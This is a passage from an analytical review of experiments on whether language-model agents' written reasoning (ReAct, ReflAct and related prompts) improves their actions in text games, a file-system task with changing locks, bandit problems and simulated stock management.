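All four models did better with ReAct thoughts than with none. The gain was largest for the bigger Llama model, which completed 37 more games with the thoughts (the 95% interval for the gain is 17 to 38 percentage points). Bhambri and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4, which scored 43 points lower when its examples contained thoughts.

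The opening plan did at least as well as ReAct with every model. An opening plan also did better than ReAct in Bhambri and colleagues' ALFWorld runs with the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, though slightly worse with Claude. But in ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, the smaller Llama model completed 27.5% of tasks with ReAct and only 14.7% with an opening plan. Kim and colleagues suggest that weaker models lose track of a plan they made many steps ago.

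Switching from ReAct to ReflAct helped some models much more than others. The smaller Llama solved 42 more games, and the larger one only three more. The paper reports an average improvement of 36.4% over ReAct in ALFWorld, but this is an average of relative gains, and the smaller Llama's gain of 108% raises it. The other three models' average gain is about 13%.

### Whether the examples matched the task

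The comparison keeps M, the match between example and query, the same in every prompt, so any difference in success must come from the thoughts or the instructions about them.

The value of M is less clear. Yao and colleagues always matched their examples to the task type. Kim and colleagues based their examples on these but don't say whether they also matched the type. The only ALFWorld example in their paper is the one with the spray bottle.

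If every agent read an example of the right type, the results show that the content of thoughts can matter when the examples match the task. They don't cover unsuitable examples, with which Bhambri and colleagues saw success collapse.

If the spray bottle example served for all six task types, the study would be stronger evidence against the similarity explanation. Only 24 of the 134 games share that example's task type, putting one object somewhere. GPT-4o completed 114 games with ReAct, so it would have completed at least 90 after reading an example of a different type. The mismatch would then have done little harm to this model, perhaps because the prompt supplied the missing commands in some other way. Still, the study wouldn't show whether better thoughts make up for a poor match, because Kim and colleagues never varied the match.

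### Stating the goal, the state or both

An agent that relates its state to its goal has to mention both. Kim and colleagues tested four more kinds of thought on Llama 3.1 8B to find out whether mentioning both is enough.

| What the thought contains | Games completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6 |
| The goal | 20.9 |
| The current state | 28.4 |
| The next action (ReAct) | 29.1 |
| The state and the goal | 29.9 |
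| The state, the goal and the next action | 39.6 |
| The state in relation to the goal (ReflAct) | 60.5 |

Restating the goal was no better than writing nothing. This is unsurprising, because the goal is already in the prompt and repeating it gives the agent no new information. Thoughts that only restated the goal had also brought no clear benefit earlier, with PaLM-540B.

The jump from 29.9% to 60.5% is harder to believe, because a thought that gives the state and the goal side by side differs very little from one that connects them. Chance doesn't explain the jump, since the interval for the difference runs from 19 to 42 points. But the paper prints neither the instructions nor the examples for the four extra variants, so readers can't check whether something else also changed, such as the opening plan.

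Jung and Jung (2026) add to the doubt in *SGG-ReflAct*, where they reran the ReflAct prompt on the same Llama model in their own code and got 35.8%. If that figure is closer to the truth, connecting state and goal may score only a few points higher than stating them.

The sample runs in *ReflAct* suggest a different reason for its success, which is that its thoughts keep track of what the agent is holding. In one run, a ReAct agent has to clean a bar of soap. It sees the soap on a countertop, writes that it will go to the sink to clean it, and leaves without picking it up. At the sink it tries to use a cloth that it doesn't have either, and fails. The ReflAct agent picks up the soap, and its next thoughts record that it has the soap.

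In another run, a ReflAct agent tries to cool a lettuce while standing at the countertop. The game prints "Nothing happens", and the agent writes that it needs to be at the fridge, then goes there. PaLM's Act-only agent made the same kind of mistake with the knife and never recovered.

In these runs, the agent seems to succeed because its thoughts record its location and possessions. But thoughts that describe only the current state should contain the same record, and they gave Llama no advantage over ReAct. Perhaps the model also needs a reminder of what the record is for, as Kim and colleagues believe, or perhaps the state-only variant was badly worded. The transcripts can't show which explanation is right, because Kim and colleagues chose them to illustrate their argument.

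In another test of content, they replaced the agent's thoughts with statements that a separately trained model generated about the current state, and success fell. The agent evidently used whatever text came before its command, even when that text guided it poorly.

### How a thought changes the next command

Kim and colleagues also examined one decision in more detail, in a game where the agent has to heat an apple and put it in the garbage can. They stopped Llama 3.1 8B just after it opened the microwave, kept the history fixed, and compared the probabilities of the next command with no thought and with each of three different thoughts.

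Without a thought, heating was the most probable command, but putting something down and going elsewhere were also plausible. A relevant thought made suitable commands more probable. Two thoughts with false or conflicting information made unsuitable commands more probable.

The swap was small and changed only the thought, so the thought must have caused the shift. This is good evidence that thoughts can influence this model's commands, but it covers only one moment in one game, so it doesn't show how often they do.

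For a broader measure, Kim and colleagues calculated entropy, which expresses how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible commands. If command a has probability p(a), the entropy is

H = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a)

Suppose an agent has four commands to choose from. If each has a probability of 0.25, the entropy with natural logarithms is log 4, or 1.39, the maximum for four options. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.22. If one command has a probability of 0.94 and the others 0.02 each, it is 0.29, and if the agent is certain, it is zero.

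Llama's entropy, averaged over all turns of the 134 games, was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with ReAct thoughts. Kim and colleagues don't specify which logarithm they used, but if it was the natural logarithm, this is roughly the difference between the second and third cases above. They conclude that thoughts make the agent more confident and focused.

That conclusion is fair, but entropy is almost guaranteed to fall when the thought names the next action. An agent that writes "Next, I need to take it" has already made its choice, and the command only carries it out. If an agent tossed a coin to choose between the fridge and the microwave and wrote down the result as its thought, the entropy of its next command would fall from 0.69 to nearly zero, even though the thought contained no reasoning.

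Low entropy also doesn't mean that the commands are good. With thoughts, Llama's average entropy fell by three quarters, but Llama completed only ten more games (39 instead of 29). Kim and colleagues don't report the entropy for ReflAct, whose thoughts often leave the next action open. If ReflAct agents were less certain than ReAct agents but more successful, that would suggest that confidence isn't what makes thoughts useful.

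They also claim that a model relies less on the earlier history when its context includes a thought. The average entropies can't show this, because a model that used the history to reach the right conclusion, wrote it down and acted on it would produce the same low entropy as one that ignored the history.

### Games that agents completed only without thoughts

Kim and colleagues compared results game by game and also found that both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B failed some games with ReAct that they had completed without thoughts.

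The totals limit how large this loss can be. GPT-4o failed 20 games with ReAct, so thoughts can have turned success into failure in at most 20. Its total rose from 102 without thoughts to 114 with them, so thoughts must have turned failure into success in 12 more games than they turned success into failure. Llama completed only 29 games without thoughts, so its limit is 29.

Kim and colleagues attribute failures to thoughts that no longer match the actual state of the room. In one failed run, the agent picked up a soap bottle from a cabinet and put it back. It then planned to search the same cabinet for a bar of soap, and got stuck in a loop. When Kim and colleagues gave the agent the ReflAct instruction at that point, with the same history, it went somewhere else and completed the task.

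The soap run supports their diagnosis in one case, but not all the lost games need such an explanation. With any two prompts, an agent is likely to win some games under only one of them, even if neither prompt is better. One could estimate how many by running two equally good ReAct prompts and counting the games won under only one, but the paper has no such comparison.

Kim and colleagues also report that the ReflAct agent never failed a game that both of the other agents completed. For GPT-4o this is a good sign, because there were at least 82 such games. It means less for the smaller Llama, where there were at most 29.

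### Why GPT-4o scored zero in one study and 85% in another

Bhambri and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on ALFWorld, and it completed no games with any prompt. The thoughts can't be responsible, because one of those prompts, Act-only, has no thoughts. But in *ReflAct*, GPT-4o completed 102 of 134 games without writing any thoughts.

The cause is almost certainly the form of the replies. Bhambri and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often explained why its last command had failed instead of giving a new one. When it did give a new command, it tended to put a justification before it. The program passed the whole line to the game, which rejected it.

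Jung and Jung describe a set-up that avoids this problem. They used the same environments and test games as Kim and colleagues but rewrote the code and published more of the details. The table compares the three studies.

| | Bhambri and colleagues | *ReflAct* | Jung and Jung |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of commands in the prompt | None | None printed | Nine commands |
| Instruction about the reply | None for GPT models | Think or reflect first, then give the action | The same, with the command after the label "Action:" |
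| How the program finds the command | Treats the whole line as the move | Not described | Reads the text after "Action:" |
| Maximum length of a reply | 100 tokens | Not stated | 512 tokens |
| GPT-4o without thoughts (%) | 0 | 76.1 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o with ReAct (%) | 0 | 85.1 | 80.6 |

GPT-4o can add any amount of explanation to a labelled command, because Jung and Jung's program ignores the explanation. If a reply has no label, the program returns an error message, and the agent loses a turn but can try again.

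The list of commands probably mattered less for this discrepancy. Bhambri and colleagues' matching examples already showed every command the agent needed, and a list wouldn't have stopped the model from writing justifications before each one. The list would matter much more with mismatched examples, because it includes cleaning, heating and cooling, the commands most often missing from the mismatched prompts.

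Bhambri and colleagues didn't write a program that would accept more of GPT-4o's replies, because the other models hadn't had one. This rule is reasonable, but they didn't apply it to instructions. Claude, which had also scored zero at first, received an extra instruction about the form of its replies, and the GPT models didn't. GPT-4o's zero therefore reflects how well its replies matched a format it wasn't given, and shouldn't count as evidence about reasoning or retrieval.

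The same problem may have affected the study's other scores to a lesser degree. A model that put a justification in front of every third command would still complete some games, and nobody could tell from the success rate that formatting errors had lowered it. Prompts with thoughts might make this worse by encouraging prose, which would fit GPT-4's drop from 70.0% to 26.7%. This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't break down GPT-4's failed commands.

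### Reruns in 2026

Two 2026 studies repeated the comparison as a baseline for their own methods. Jung and Jung used three of the original models. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, added two newer ones, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld games completed.

| Study | Model | No thoughts | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and Jung | GPT-4o | 78.4 | 80.6 | 89.6 |
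| Jung and Jung | GPT-4o-mini | 44.0 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
| Jung and Jung | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 29.9 | 35.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 81.3 | 86.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.6 | 84.3 | 86.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 67.2 | 85.1 | 93.3 |

The order is the same in every row, including those for the newer models. (The last two GPT-4o scores are identical to Kim and colleagues' down to the game, so they may not come from an independent run.)

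The two studies disagree about which step brings the improvement. In Jung and Jung's runs, ReAct thoughts raised the score by only two or three games over using no thoughts, which could easily be chance. ReflAct then added 12 games for GPT-4o, 23 for GPT-4o-mini and 8 for Llama. In Liu and colleagues' runs with the newer models, ReAct thoughts added 16 games for Qwen and 17 for DeepSeek. ReflAct added only seven and three more, and neither of its gains is clearly different from zero.

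Differences in set-up may explain some of this. Jung and Jung stopped each ALFWorld run after 30 steps, and Liu and colleagues after 50. GPT-4o's score without thoughts ranges from 67% to 78% across the three studies, though the test should be the same. That 11-point spread is as large as many of the effects in the table, so the exact size of any one gain is not very reliable.

In Jung and Jung's results, reflecting on the goal helped Llama with some types of task and hurt it with others. With ReflAct, Llama completed 30 of the 42 games in which it had to move one object or examine it under a lamp, compared with 13 with ReAct. But in the 75 games that required cleaning, heating or cooling an object, it completed only 10 with ReflAct, compared with 23 with ReAct. A weak model that keeps comparing its state with the final goal may be more likely to skip the cleaning, heating or cooling needed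 to reach it.

To address this, their own method has the agent first write a plan with four subgoals. Each later thought names the current subgoal and describes the agent's progress towards it. With this method, Llama completed 36 of the same 75 games. The improvement over ReflAct is too large to be due to chance, but the method added a plan as well as a new kind of thought, so the thoughts may not account for all of it.

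To separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the thoughts' content, Jung and Jung gave Llama the plan in ScienceWorld and had it keep reflecting on the final goal. Success rose from 25.6% to 27.5%. When the thoughts also referred to the current subgoal, success reached 33.6%. This suggests that the content of the thoughts mattered more than the presence of the plan, but the second gain was 13 tasks out of 211, and its uncertainty interval runs from a 3-point loss to a 15-point gain.

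ScienceWorld also offers a comparison missing from Bhambri and colleagues' figures on invalid commands. The game rejected 35.3% of GPT-4o's commands with ReAct, 34.2% with ReflAct and 20.9% without thoughts. Yet the agent completed fewer tasks without thoughts (53.6%) than with ReAct (59.2%) or ReflAct (55.5%). An agent that thinks can apparently issue more invalid commands and still complete more tasks, so a high rate of invalid commands isn't good evidence that its thoughts are useless.

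ReflAct doesn't always beat ReAct, as the ScienceWorld scores show. On AppWorld, it did worse in three of Liu and colleagues' six comparisons. DeepSeek's success rate on the harder set of tasks was 56.1% with ReAct and 48.7% with ReflAct. They suspect that free-form reflection can end up justifying an action that works against the goal.

Writing thoughts at all made a much bigger difference for GPT-4o on AppWorld. On the easier tasks, it succeeded 17.9% of the time without thoughts, 48.8% with ReAct and 47.6% with ReflAct.

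## Swapping an agent's reasoning at the moment it acts

The swap in *ReflAct* covered one decision in one household game. Mouseli and Moayedi swapped thoughts in 218 pairs of saved histories from a file-management task, and whether the agent moved a file depended almost entirely on the thought. When Qwen3-8B received a thought written for a history in which the file was unlocked, it tried to move a locked file in 43 of 114 cases. It did so in 45 cases when the file was unlocked.

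This task's prompt contains no worked examples and lists every command, so neither a well-matched example nor a missing command can explain the results, though either might in ALFWorld.

### A file system whose locks change

The file system has three log files and a report. Each file is in one of two folders, /logs or /archive, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent types one command per turn, and an episode lasts at most eight turns. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to the archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The opening message gives the state of every lock. Once the agent has issued commands two, four and six, a background job picks one file at random and toggles its lock. A message names the file but doesn't show whether it is now locked.

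In one printed episode, alpha.log starts unlocked, while beta.log, gamma.log and the report start locked. The agent goes to /logs and finds beta.log and gamma.log there. The job then toggles gamma.log. A toggle reverses the lock, so gamma.log must now be unlocked, and the agent can move it at once. After the move, the job toggles beta.log, which must then be unlocked too, so the agent can also move it. A third toggle locks beta.log again, but by then it is in the archive and the task is complete.

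The agent in this episode was a Qwen3-8B that wrote no thoughts. It checked the lock with a separate command after every toggle instead of relying on the inference, which is safe but uses a turn each time. It finished on its eighth and last turn.

In general, let L₀ be the last lock value that appeared in the history, with 1 for locked and 0 for unlocked, and let k be the number of toggles since then. The current lock is

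L = (L₀ + k) mod 2

Every message and command stays in the prompt, so the agent always has the information it needs to work this out.

### Writing thoughts and keeping them

A thought might help because the agent works something out while writing it, or because the agent can reread it several turns later. A ReAct agent could benefit in both ways, since its thoughts stay in the prompt. Mouseli and Moayedi separated the two effects by running Qwen3-8B (500 episodes per set-up) and Qwen3.5-9B (300 per set-up) with their reasoning mode on and off.

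They measured how often agents broke the rule about locked files. The violation rate V is the number of attempts to move or delete a locked file in /logs, divided by all attempts to move or delete a file there. Two differences then separate the effects:

Δ(writing) = V(no thoughts) − V(thoughts written, then deleted)

Δ(keeping) = V(thoughts written, then deleted) − V(thoughts written and kept)

The table gives violation rates in percent. The third row is for the models' standard format, in which the program deletes each thought after the turn but keeps the short reply that follows it.

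| Set-up | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 22.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Thoughts written, then deleted with the replies | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Thoughts deleted, replies kept | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Thoughts and replies kept | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

For Qwen3-8B, writing thoughts lowered the rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping them lowered it by another 0.5 points, which could be chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, writing thoughts lowered the rate by 10.4 points, and keeping them lowered it by about 1.4 more. The evidence that writing matters more is weaker for Qwen3.5-9B, because the effect of keeping thoughts could be as large as 44% of the effect of writing them, compared with 7.6% for Qwen3-8B.

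Qwen3-8B archived 1.43 log files per episode when it wrote thoughts and then lost them, compared with 0.82 when it wrote none, so these agents weren't avoiding violations by hardly moving anything. Qwen3-8B also checked locks about half as often when it lost its thoughts as when it wrote none.

Keeping thoughts helped more in episodes with sixteen turns and seven toggles, where it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 2.8 points. It also raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate of complete success in the short episodes from 53% to 65%, mainly because the agent locked the report more often.

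The small effect of keeping thoughts also depends on the prompt format. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B with a plain-text prompt, closer to ReAct's, that included a short example with a sentence of reasoning before each command. When the program deleted the agent's earlier thoughts, the agent mostly stopped writing new ones. On 87% of turns, it wrote fewer than 20 characters before the command. Its violation rate was 17.7%, compared with 7.6% when its thoughts stayed in the prompt. The agent seems to have imitated its own recent turns more than the example, so deleting old thoughts from a ReAct prompt could also stop the agent from writing new ones.

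Other studies found larger benefits from keeping thoughts. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping them improved Qwen3-8B's results by roughly 3% to 5% on a multi-turn tool-use benchmark. *DeepTool* (2026) reports gains on all seven of its benchmarks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of language models, found the largest gains in long searches and software engineering.

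A likely explanation is that thoughts are worth keeping when they contain something the agent can't find elsewhere. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that agents later had to repeat, extend or revise their reasoning in 67.3% of cases when a plan or conclusion existed only in an earlier thought, and in 36.2% once it was also recorded somewhere else, such as in a file or a program's output. In the file-system task, the history always contains the facts needed to work out a lock again, so an agent loses little without its old thoughts.

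### When a note goes out of date

A note that stays in the prompt can also mislead the agent. Mouseli and Moayedi looked for moments when an agent's last remark about a file's lock, such as "beta.log is unlocked", was still correct. They then continued each history with and without a new toggle of that file's lock. The agent's replies, which contained these remarks, stayed in the prompt, while its longer thoughts were deleted.

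The table shows how often the agent tried to move the file in the 75 cases where the note described it as unlocked. Every such attempt after the toggle is a violation.

| Model | New thought before the command? | No toggle | Toggle locks the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 52 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 40 | 1 |

Without a new thought, Qwen3-8B acted almost as if the toggle hadn't happened. It did better with no notes, when the prompt contained just the commands and messages, moving the newly locked file in only 10 of the 75 cases.

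Another 75 cases per model had a note describing the file as locked, followed by a toggle that unlocked it. The researchers combined both directions in one measure of how well the agent's moves followed the toggle. For Qwen3-8B with a new thought, moves fell from 52 to 21 when the toggle locked the file and rose from 0 to 19 when the toggle unlocked it, which gives

(31 + 19) / 150 = 0.33

Without a new thought, the value was 0.07. For Qwen3.5-9B, a new thought raised it from 0.11 to 0.31. The value would reach 1 only if an agent moved the file every time it was unlocked, and other commands were often reasonable too.

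All 21 violations that Qwen3-8B committed after a new thought involved a file that had been toggled before. In 11 of those thoughts, the agent wrote that the file had been toggled "again" but still concluded that it was unlocked. The researchers then numbered the announcements (for example, "Event after command 4") without giving any lock values. When they reran both versions, numbering reduced violations from 26 to 13 for the agent with thoughts but had no clear effect on the agent without them. This is good evidence that Qwen3-8B used its thoughts to work out whether a file was locked, since making that step easier helped only when the agent wrote it down.

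### Filler, borrowed thoughts and an accurate table

A model that writes a long thought also does more computation before it acts, which might help regardless of what the thought contains. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved histories per model and varied what came just before the command. One version replaced the model's thought with a row of dots of the same length. Another used a thought from a different episode. A third had no thought but included a correct table of every file's lock and location.

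The table gives violations out of all attempts to move or delete a file in /logs, with the rate in brackets.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Thought from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Correct table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
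| The model's own thought | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The dots didn't help, so the benefit came from what the thoughts contained. This is a stricter test than Bhambri and colleagues' placebo, which changed only the thoughts in the examples. Fluent thoughts about the right kind of task also didn't help Qwen3-8B if they described the wrong files.

The result for the correct table is more surprising. The models almost always answered correctly when asked about a lock after seeing the table, yet Qwen3-8B often tried to move files that the table listed as locked. It also checked locks only 18 times instead of 155 and issued 148 move commands instead of 79. Its violation rate fell, but the number of violations rose from 21 to 32.

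Knowing which files were locked was therefore not enough, and the ordinary episodes also suggest this. When Qwen3-8B wrote no thoughts, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file whose last stated value was "locked" and which hadn't been toggled since. In those cases, the agent only had to apply the rule to a fact already in its prompt. The researchers conclude that thoughts help both by tracking changes to the locks and by connecting the locks to the commands that the task allows. For Qwen3-8B, most of the benefit in ordinary episodes seems to come from making that connection.

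### The swap

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether an agent acts on its thought or on its history when the two disagree. They made two copies of a saved history that differed in one word, the opening lock value of one log file, which no later message mentioned. The model wrote a thought for each copy. The researchers then combined each copy with each thought and recorded the next command.

| Actual lock of the file | Thought written for | Qwen3-8B moves the file (of 114) | Qwen3.5-9B moves the file (of 104) |
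|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Locked | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Unlocked | 43 | 41 |
| Unlocked | Locked | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| Unlocked | Unlocked | 45 | 41 |

Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs when the thought was false for the history, almost as often as when the thought was true. In the last row, where the file was unlocked and the thought was correct, it moved the file in only 45 pairs and chose another command in the rest.

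With the locked history, changing the thought raised Qwen3-8B's rate of moving the file from 0% to 38%. With either thought, changing the history altered the decision in at most 2 of the 114 pairs. Changing the history did affect the probability of the move command, but less than changing the thought did.

In another set of pairs, the file's lock was toggled once, so the agent had to reverse the opening value. Without a thought, Qwen3-8B followed the outdated value, moving the file in 17 of 122 pairs when it was now locked and in 4 when it was now unlocked. With its own thought, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. When the researchers swapped the thoughts, it moved the locked file in 39 and the unlocked file in 4. Qwen3.5-9B's results on this test provide little evidence about the swap, because even with a correct thought it moved the unlocked file in only 12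 of 303 pairs.

Editing the examples tests this less directly, because the edits also change the commands the agent issues and the rooms it sees. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses the same approach as the swap on intermediate texts such as checklists, editing the text and checking whether the decision changes as the edit requires. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar influence when they moved reasoning from one decision to another in a grid world.

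The swap replaces the whole thought, though, including any decision about what to do next, so Mouseli and Moayedi also tried changing only the explicit statements about the file's lock. In all but one pair, this didn't change whether the agent moved the file. For example, one edited Qwen3.5-9B thought listed alpha.log as "unlocked" but still included the old conclusion not to touch it, and the agent left the file alone.

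The agent thus appears to follow the conclusion or plan at the end of its thought more than the facts listed before it. Since the edits came after the model had written its plan, they don't show whether those facts had shaped the plan.

### Which tasks need thoughts

These results don't necessarily apply to other agents. Both models are small, come from one developer and were trained to write thoughts before answering. Thoughts lowered the violation rate at every size of Qwen3 tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but even the largest of these is small compared with today's leading models. The swaps also covered single decisions, not whole episodes.

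The task matters at least as much. Mouseli and Moayedi designed theirs so that agents had to track a changing state. When an agent is told that the job has toggled beta.log, moving the file may be right or wrong depending on what happened several turns earlier, so the agent can't choose correctly by repeating what it did after the last announcement.

In ALFWorld, an agent can often imitate the example in its prompt. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* includes a prompt with a worked example of putting a spray bottle on a toilet, followed by the task of putting a soap bottle in one. Once the agent has found the soap bottle, it can copy the next commands and change the noun and the numbers. It still has to keep track of what it is holding, but it can get much further without thoughts than it could with the locks, because the rooms don't change by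 themselves.

In *Think Fast and Slow*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to decide at each step how much to think. It completed 92.5% of 200 ALFWorld games and wrote no explicit reasoning on 55% of its steps. A variant that skipped reasoning on 93% of steps still completed 81.5%. An agent trained with a more common method completed 83.5%, although it wrote the longest type of thought on 77% of steps. These results show that most steps in ALFWorld can be routine, but not that a ReAct agent could skip as many thoughts, because training may have taught these agents what a prompted agent would have to get from examples or thoughts.

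Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also can't do some tasks reliably without writing something down. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next word. If a task needs more, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that filler can't replace those results, however the model was trained. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper limits on how long a computation Google's Gemma 3 models can do without such written steps.

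In one of He and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B had to name which of 60 possible orientations an object was in after a series of rotations. With four rotations, it was right 62% of the time when it could use its thought. When filler replaced the thought, no model they tested scored above 3%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing.

By this standard, the file-system task doesn't require thoughts. A lock's state depends only on whether the number of toggles is odd or even, and a transformer can in principle count without writing anything. But the Qwen3 models also scored no more than 3% without thoughts on a version of the rotation problem that counting would solve. A transformer's theoretical abilities are evidently a poor guide to what a particular model has learned to do. Whether an agent needs thoughts therefore depends on what the task requires and how much of it the model can already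 do without writing.

*Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a customer service test in which agents had to write a thought before every step. GPT-4.1 did better than usual on airline tasks, but its score on retail tasks fell from 63.5% to 52.5%.

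## When an agent's thoughts do not lead to better actions

In the file-system swap, the agent's next command depended almost entirely on the thought just before it, even when that thought was false. In other studies, by contrast, agents seem to reason correctly and then act as if they hadn't. But in several of the examples those studies print, the conclusion in the thought doesn't fit the facts listed there, and the action follows that conclusion.

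### Correct scores and the wrong button

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit problems in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. The agent has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from a set of buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average. It has to divide its presses between buttons it has rarely tried and the one that has given the best rewards so far.

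The prompt asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to use a standard solution called the upper confidence bound (UCB). If the agent has made t presses, nᵢ of them on button i, and x̄ᵢ is that button's average reward so far, the button's score is

UCBᵢ = x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

The second term is large for a button the agent has rarely pressed and infinite for one it has never pressed. Under the rule, the agent presses the button with the highest score.

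The researchers extracted the scores from the model's written rationales and counted a rationale as correct if its top-scoring button was the right one, even if the arithmetic was off. By this standard, 87% of the rationales were correct. But the agent chose the optimal button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it made a "greedy" choice, meaning the best button it had already tried. Judging by a caption, these are probably shares of all steps. If so, the agent acted on about a quarter of its correct rationales (21 out of 87). The paper's figures aren't fully consistent, as the greedy share is 64% in the introduction and the share of correct rationales is 89% in the appendix.

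The agent must have made every greedy choice while at least one button was still untried, because once it has tried them all, the best button it has tried is also the best overall, and the researchers count that choice as optimal. On those steps, a rationale was correct as long as it gave an untried button the top score, so the agent could get it right without doing any arithmetic.

In an example from Schmied and colleagues, the agent has pressed only the blue and green buttons. It gives them scores of about 1.17 and 1.47, gives the other buttons infinite scores, and adds "We'll explore these later". It then writes that green has the highest score and presses green. Schmied and colleagues present this as a failure to act on knowledge, but the action matches the agent's claim that green scores highest. The mistake is in that claim, which contradicts the scores the agent has just given.

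If the example is typical, Gemma behaved much like the agents in the file-system task, which followed the plan at the end of a thought more than the facts listed earlier. The study doesn't report how often the written conclusion named the wrong button.

Reasoning still helped. With ten buttons, the 27B model tried about 65% of them when it reasoned and 25% when it didn't. When the researchers had it try every button once at the start, it came close to matching the UCB rule, so its main weakness was exploration.

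They then trained the two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which made the models more likely to produce reasoning and actions that earned more reward. Both models lost less reward afterwards, and the share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. A bonus for pressing untried buttons raised that share further, from 50% to 70%. When the 2B model was trained without written reasoning, it barely matched the untrained model that reasoned.

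The paper concludes that training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing, but that gap was measured only in the 27B model, which wasn't trained. The trained models explored more, but nobody checked whether they also followed their own calculations more often.

*PaperGuide* (2026) measured the gap before and after training, in a version with three buttons. When its reasoning was correct, Qwen2.5-7B pressed the correct button 41.6% of the time before training and 50.3% after. But its reasoning was correct on only 13.7% of steps before training and 16.5% after, while guessing would be right a third of the time. The test may have failed to read many of the models' answers.

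### Correct diagnoses and expensive orders

Newer models also have trouble turning a correct observation into a good decision. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four of them manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Each week the agent had to write a rationale and place an order, while problems such as port congestion or a failing supplier showed up only as noisy symptoms.

All four models named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually in the week they began. Their costs differed much more. If C is the total cost of a run, the skill score is

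skill = (C_simple − C_agent) / (C_simple − C_reference)

A score of 0 means the agent did as well as a simple ordering rule that ignores all symptoms, and a score of 1 means it matched a reference program that is given the same information as the agent plus how likely each problem is to start and end. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49, Grok 4.5 scored −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −0.23. Grok and DeepSeek named the problems slightly sooner than the others, but they would have saved money by ignoring the symptoms and following the simple rule.

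However, an agent can identify a problem and still make a poor ordering decision. In one run, Claude correctly identified a congested port. After two weeks with no stock, it ordered nothing, writing that it already had 104 units in transit and that ordering more would only add to an oversized pipeline. Much of that stock was stuck behind the congestion. As with the green button, the decision followed from the rationale, but Claude did not connect the congestion to the units in transit, though its rationale included both.

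The gap between thoughts and actions can also look larger than it is when a study only checks whether the reasoning mentions the right action. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision didn't include it. This often happened when the guideline allowed two or three treatments. The model listed the right one among the options but then asked for more information, so its reasoning hadn't settled on that treatment.

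### Available information in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure what an agent believes without relying only on what it writes. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a 9 × 9 grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent saw the whole grid at every turn. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

To estimate the model's beliefs, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on its internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The probes predicted the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Their combined predictions gave a probability q(s) for each possible state s. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model direct questions, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall.

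To estimate how much the agent valued each state, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from choices. If T(s, a) is the state that follows action a, and g is the value of a state, the method looks for values that make the agent's actual moves as probable as possible under

p(a | s) = exp(g(T(s, a))) / Σₐ′ exp(g(T(s, a′)))

The belief-action gap R is the expected value the agent gives up by not choosing the best move according to its estimated beliefs:

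R = maxₐ′ E_q[g(T(s, a′))] − E_q[g(T(s, a))]

In an invented example from the paper, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, even though moving up has an expected value of 3.95.

The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned, so its moves fitted its estimated beliefs better after reasoning. But the probes became less accurate, finding the exact position in states they hadn't seen in training 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The gaps are also only as reliable as the estimated values, which predicted just 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

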